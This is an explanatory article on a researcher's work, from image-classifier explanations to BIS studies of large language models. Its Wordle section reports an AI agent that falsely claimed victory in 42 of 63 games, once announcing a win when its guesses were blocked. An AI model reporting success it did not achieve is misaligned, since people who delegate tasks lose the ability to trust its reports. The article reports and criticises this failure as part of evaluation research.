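The Swiss avalanche warning service first tested the model live in the winter of 2020–21. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues reported in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (2025) that the model agreed with the published levels about 70% of the time. It did worse when weak layers persisted in the snow. The service has since adopted the model as an aid for its forecasters, who still decide the level themselves.

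### Showing what an image classifier relies on

A neural network may label a photograph "dog" because of the dog, or because dogs in its training pictures often stood on grass. The label alone doesn't show which. Some existing methods use the network's internal signals to mark the important areas, but the maps are often blurred. Others repeatedly hide parts of the image and record how the answer changes, which is slow.

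In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), a paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Steven Stalder, Nathanaël Perraudin and colleagues, including Pérez-Cruz, instead trained a second network, the explainer, to produce the map directly. They left the original classifier unchanged.

For an image $x$, the explainer produces a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask keeps the pixels near 1 and blacks out those near 0. In outline, training minimises

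$$L_{\text{class}}(m\odot x) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{entropy}}\big((1-m)\odot x\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}}(m) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{smooth}}(m)$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and the $\lambda$ values set the importance of each term. The first term is low if the classifier still recognises the right objects in the part that remains. The second is low if the classifier is as uncertain as possible about the part that the mask removes. The third term penalises large masks and the fourth penalises ragged ones.

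Two extreme masks show why all the terms are needed. A mask that keeps the entire image does well on the first two terms but gets the largest area penalty. An empty mask has no area penalty, but the classifier can't recognise the dog in the visible part and still can in the removed part. The best mask keeps a small region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the dog, and removing that region prevents it from doing so.

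The explainer makes a separate mask for each class, so in a picture of a dog and a cat it can mark the two animals separately. Once trained, it produces the masks in a single pass through the network. The team tested it on two standard photo collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and Microsoft COCO 2014. Its masks had sharper edges than those of established methods and scored better in quantitative comparisons.

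Some of those comparisons used object outlines drawn by people. This is a reasonable check on sharpness but less useful for finding out what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises dogs by the grass, an accurate mask should show the grass and would score badly against an outline of the dog. The method also requires a new explainer for each classifier, and the explainer is itself a neural network whose workings are hard to inspect.

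### Parliament, fish and passwords

In the DemocraSci project, Pérez-Cruz and his colleagues turned the digitised records of the Swiss parliament into structured data that researchers can search and analyse. He also helped produce an ecotoxicology benchmark data set for comparing models that predict the toxicity of chemicals to fish and other water life.

He also worked on password security. PassGAN (2017), which he developed with Briland Hitaj and others before joining the SDSC, showed that a neural network could learn the patterns in people's passwords from leaked ones. Its successor, PassGPT, uses a large language model and guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as methods like PassGAN, according to the SDSC.

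### Spiden

On 5 January 2024, Spiden (2024) announced that Pérez-Cruz would join full-time as Head of Machine Learning Research and AI. Spiden, now called Liom, is a company in Pfäffikon, in the canton of Schwyz, that Leo Grünstein founded in 2017. It is developing a wrist-worn device to measure blood glucose without a needle. The device uses spectroscopy, which examines how light interacts with tissue, and machine learning to estimate the glucose level from the signal.

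In the same announcement, Spiden reported an average error of 9% relative to the standard measurement. If the standard measurement was 100 milligrams per decilitre, an error of that size would give a reading of 91 or 109. But the company achieved this accuracy with a portable device that it calibrated separately for each person. It still had to remove the need for calibration and shrink the equipment to fit on a wrist.

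Spiden planned to launch the product by the end of 2025. The regional business agency Greater Zurich Area later gave mid-2027 as the target.

It is unclear how long Pérez-Cruz stayed at Spiden. His SDSC page still lists the company as his current employer, and his BIS biography doesn't mention it.

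## What does he do at the Bank for International Settlements?

Pérez-Cruz is an adviser on innovation at the BIS, where he writes mostly about what large language models can do and how central banks and bank supervisors might use them. The views in his BIS publications are those of their authors, not necessarily those of the BIS.

He joined between January 2024 and February 2025. His first BIS paper, dated 4 January 2024, has an ETH Zurich email address, and Spiden announced his full-time appointment the next day. By February 2025 he had a BIS address. *A foundational model for macroeconomic times series forecasting and nowcasting* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a workshop of 18–20 February 2025, also lists him under the BIS.

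He had worked on economic questions before. He had written early papers on market volatility and the insolvency of insurers, and in 2018 he published one on economic complexity, the study of countries' economies through their products.

### A logic puzzle for GPT-4

His first BIS paper, *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2024), describes a small experiment with Hyun Song Shin, an economist at the bank. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a logic puzzle that had gone viral in 2015. In the puzzle, Cheryl tells Albert the month of her birthday and Bernard the day, and both know that it is one of ten dates. The table shows these dates and the months that Perez-Cruz and Shin used in a second version.

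| Original month | Changed month | Possible days |
|---|---|---|
| May | October | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | January | 17, 18 |
| July | April | 14, 16 |
| August | December | 14, 15, 17 |

Three statements are enough to find the date:

1. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday, but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. The days 18 and 19 each appear only once, so Bernard would know the answer if Cheryl had told him one of them. Albert can rule that out only if his month is neither May nor June.
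2. Bernard says that he now knows. His day can't be 14, which would leave both July and August possible. The remaining dates are 16 July, 15 August and 17 August.
3. Albert says that he now knows too. If his month were August, he would still have two dates to choose from, so the answer is 16 July.

GPT-4 solved the original puzzle in all three runs and explained it differently each time. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the months and renamed the characters. The logic stayed the same, and the correct answer became 16 April. In the first run of the altered puzzle, GPT-4 eliminated 19 October and both January dates but kept the other two October dates, and it answered 17 December. The second run was also wrong. The third reached 16 April, but without valid reasoning.

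In the first two of these runs, GPT-4 referred to May and June, although neither month was in the new puzzle. These errors suggest more strongly than the scores do that it was relying on the familiar text. Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that its mastery of the logic was superficial and that it didn't detect when it had reached a dead end. They advised central banks to be careful about using such models for rigorous economic analysis.

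Six runs on one model are very few. If the wording made no difference, the three runs with sound reasoning would all have fallen on the original version by chance one time in 20. Four runs had the right final answer, and a split of those at least this favourable to the original version would happen by chance one time in five.

The new names may also have made the puzzle harder. Perez-Cruz and Shin report in their *Online annex for “Testing the cognitive limits of large language models”* that Cheryl, Albert and Bernard became Jonnie, John and Jon, which are much easier to confuse. They didn't try other prompts or change the model's randomness setting. In their view, a user who coaxes out the right answer learns how to handle the model, but this doesn't make the model's reasoning more reliable.

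They also predicted that this particular failure would soon disappear, because later models would be trained on text that included their paper. A later model's success on the same puzzle would therefore be weak evidence of reasoning.

### Can an AI agent play Wordle?

A year later, the two turned to AI agents, by which they meant language models that operate a computer by themselves, using the screen, mouse and keyboard. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) tested them mainly on Wordle, a *New York Times* game in which the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, the tiles turn green for a correct letter in the correct place, yellow for a correct letter in the wrong place, and grey for a letter that isn't in the word.

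The researchers used the 63 daily puzzles from 10 November 2024 to 12 January 2025, leaving out 24 December. Anthropic's Claude played on the website as an agent. In a simpler test, the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only had to suggest words, and received a screenshot of the board after each guess.

| Set-up | Solved | Falsely claimed victory | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
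| Claude operating a computer | 17 | 42 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with screenshots | 34 | 16 | 13 |
| o1 with screenshots | 50 | 5 | 8 |

The agent handled much of the website well, dealing with privacy notices, closing the instructions and trying again when a click had no effect. But it sometimes misread the colours, and it didn't delete words that the game had rejected. On 29 December it entered WALK, which has only four letters, and then tried MASH without deleting WALK. This left WALKM in the row, an invalid word that blocked all later guesses. Claude suggested three more words and announced that it had won with the last, HAPPY.

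Perez-Cruz and Shin considered these false claims particularly worrying, because anyone who leaves a task to an agent needs to know when it has failed. Claude did better with screenshots, but that test also used a more detailed prompt and a larger, uncluttered image, so the difference between 17 and 34 doesn't isolate the effect of operating a computer.

When o1 received correct feedback, it played about as well as a skilled person, in the researchers' own judgement. With screenshots it misread fewer than 2% of the letters, yet it lost 13 games, or about a fifth. A game that takes four guesses has 20 coloured letters. If the chance of misreading each one is 1%, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

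$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

At a 2% error rate, it rises to 33%. If every misreading lost the game, an error rate of about 1.15% would be enough to lose a fifth of the games. But few misreadings had to lose the game, since the model could have checked the picture again. In seven of the lost games, o1 flagged the feedback as contradictory but didn't check its own reading of it.

Claude's results in other games were similarly mixed. In a quiz with photographs of 52 people in the news, it identified 37 and asked for hints when it was unsure. In a history quiz, it knew where each event belonged but repeatedly placed it too low on the on-screen timeline. On one of the two days, it noticed that it was losing points this way but still couldn't correct the mistake.

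### The case for testing whole tasks

From these results, Perez-Cruz and Shin argued that researchers should test AI systems on whole tasks. A mathematics exam measures a person's mathematics because the examiner can assume that the person can find the answer box, notice a typing error and follow the instructions. A language model may solve the equation but fail at the other steps, so a high score on the hard part is a poor guide to whether it can do the job.

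They gave monetary policy as an example. Running a forecasting model is routine, but when inflation rose quickly in 2021, policymakers also had to recognise gaps in their knowledge, look for other evidence and change course.

They considered two objections. One is that a general system might not need to do everything itself, because a gatekeeper model could pass each problem to a specialist, such as a system for predicting protein structures. They replied that the gatekeeper would have to evaluate both the specialists' work and its own choice of specialist. This is a good reason to test the combined system on whole tasks, but it doesn't show that each specialist needs the same test.

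The other objection is that a truly general intelligence would learn to correct itself along the way, so self-correction needs no separate test. Pérez-Cruz and Shin called this circular. They added that current models are trained partly on human feedback and worked examples, and that some abilities will appear only if developers train for them explicitly. Whether self-correction is one of those abilities is an empirical question that they couldn't settle with their games.

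### How the two studies have aged

The 2024 conclusion that language models lack the rigour for demanding analysis no longer holds for the best models. In early 2025, Perez-Cruz and Shin noted that the best models still had single-digit scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. They predicted that models would beat such tests sooner than most people expected, and scores have since risen steeply.

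A test such as ARC-AGI-3, made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, is closer to what Perez-Cruz and Shin were asking for than a written exam is. But a high score on it wouldn't show whether a model will report its own failures, which was their main concern about Wordle, because a benchmark can count the problems a model solves without recording its output about the others. Success in a game with a definite goal also wouldn't show that a model can make a policy decision from incomplete and contradictory evidence.

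### Copilots, agents and forecasting

In the 2025 paper, Perez-Cruz and Shin expected central banks to use AI first as a copilot that helps staff with tasks such as coding and writing reports. Agents that replace people in some roles would come later and would still need human oversight.

*Artificial intelligence and human capital* (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, April 2025), a bulletin that Pérez-Cruz co-wrote, applied these two scenarios to central banks' staffing. Copilots were already in daily use, while agents could transform the work over the next decade. Under either scenario, the banks would need to retrain staff and hire specialists. Hiring may be difficult, since almost 90% of the central banks in a 2024 survey said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years. Public institutions often can't match private salaries for AI experts, and some may recruit only citizens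 or only through civil service exams.

Pérez-Cruz has also helped produce practical guidance and tools. In December 2024 he and three co-authors published *Large language models: a primer for economists*. According to the BIS, it takes readers from preparing data to evaluating results, using more than 60,000 news articles to study what people thought was moving the US stock market.

The forecasting model from the February 2025 workshop became BISTRO, short for BIS Time-series Regression Oracle. Economists usually build a separate model for each forecasting problem. The article *BISTRO* describes a single model for many economic series, based on the same technology as large language models. For example, a user can make a baseline forecast of inflation and then see how the forecast changes under a different assumption about another variable.

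Pérez-Cruz wrote the accompanying paper, *Introducing BISTRO* (2026), with Batuhan Koyuncu, Byeungchun Kwon, Marco Lombardi and Shin. They reported that the model performed well against traditional econometric methods, and they made the code public so other economists could try it on their own data.

He has since also returned to agents. The economics index RePEc lists a BIS working paper by Lombardi, Taejin Park and Pérez-Cruz, *MaRCo@BIS: AI-agentic econometric analysis for central bankers*. Judging by the title, it is about using agents for economists' own statistical work.

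### Explaining models and tracing cryptoassets

Two other papers from 2025 deal with regulation. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) asked what regulators should do when a bank can't fully explain its AI model. The question is close to his earlier work on image classifiers, but here a rejected loan applicant or a supervisor may need the explanation.

One method finds the smallest change that would reverse a decision. An applicant might learn that the bank would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Other methods estimate how much each input contributed to the result. All these methods can produce explanations that sound plausible but don't match what the model did, and a small change in the input can lead to a very different explanation.

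Existing guidelines generally require closer checks for riskier models, and models that are hard to explain often count as risky. The requirements are therefore strictest for the models least able to meet them. Pérez-Cruz and his co-authors suggested that regulators could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could limit their use to certain types of risk or set a minimum for the result. A minimum would limit the damage from a bad model but wouldn't help anyone find the error.

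The other paper, *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025), proposed a score from 0 to 100 for how clean a cryptoasset's history is. Banks and exchanges would check the score when someone wanted to convert the asset into ordinary money. A strict system would accept only coins that had passed through approved wallets, while a lenient one would reject only those linked to known criminal addresses.

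The method suits bitcoin best, because its public ledger records where each amount came from. Stablecoins, which are usually tied to an ordinary currency, mix together within a wallet, so a score would have to rely on the wallet's past transactions. Aldasoro and colleagues expected criminals to respond by moving to new wallets, and suggested that the score could account for this. They didn't test the proposal on real transactions.

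### Checking bank capital instruments

In August 2026, Pérez-Cruz returned to whether a language model could do careful analytical work. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, he, Rishabh and Uchil used one to compare long legal documents and left the final judgement to experts.

The documents were about Additional Tier 1 (AT1) instruments, which are securities with no repayment date. They pay interest in normal times, though the issuing bank may cancel the payments. If the bank gets into serious trouble, investors can lose their money or receive shares instead. Regulation sets the conditions under which this must happen, and each security's prospectus sets out the contract. A clause that differs slightly from the regulation may go unnoticed for years but matter a great deal in a crisis.

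The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to compare the AT1 prospectuses of ten large European banks with the rules that applied to each, looking for places where a prospectus narrowed, extended, omitted, obscured or contradicted a requirement. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, the team ran every comparison five times, without giving the model its earlier results. The runs produced 576 findings, or 193 after the team merged duplicates.

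| Number of runs in which a finding appeared | Findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 45 |

The team kept the 79 findings that appeared in at least four runs. About two thirds of them concerned the conditions under which investors bear losses. Repetition helps remove random errors, but a model may make the same mistake about a clause five times in a row. An expert therefore needs to read the 79 passages, and some of the differences may be legal.

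To check the method, the team applied it to two banks whose contracts later led to disputes. Swiss rules required Credit Suisse's AT1 securities to absorb losses before the bank received public support. The bank's prospectus added the condition that the support had to improve its capital adequacy, or be about to do so. In March 2023 Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity, and the Swiss regulator ordered it to write off AT1 securities worth about 16.5 billion francs. Investors challenged the decision, disputing whether the liquidity met the condition, and the case was still open in August 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro flagged the added condition in all five runs.

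India's Yes Bank issued AT1 bonds in 2013, 2016 and 2017. Under the 2013 contract, shareholders had to take losses before bondholders did. The Reserve Bank of India dropped that requirement in 2015, and the later bonds followed the new rules. When Yes Bank was rescued in 2020, the 2016 and 2017 bondholders lost everything and the 2013 bond survived. The model, using the rules in force in 2020, flagged the 2013 clause in all five runs and did not flag the later bonds for the same issue.

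Both cases could have been in GPT-5.5 Pro's training data, so the team removed names, dates and other identifying details before the test. When they also changed the wording so that the contract and the rule agreed, the model stopped reporting the difference. In the birthday puzzle in 2024, by contrast, GPT-4's answers changed when only irrelevant details had changed.

The control rules out that the model was simply repeating a story from its training data. That data may still have helped, since a model trained on text about Credit Suisse might be more likely to pick out clauses of that kind. The researchers also knew in advance which differences they were looking for. Before supervisors use the method routinely, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to test it on documents that experts have assessed independently, to find out how many of the flagged differences matter and how many important ones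 the model misses.
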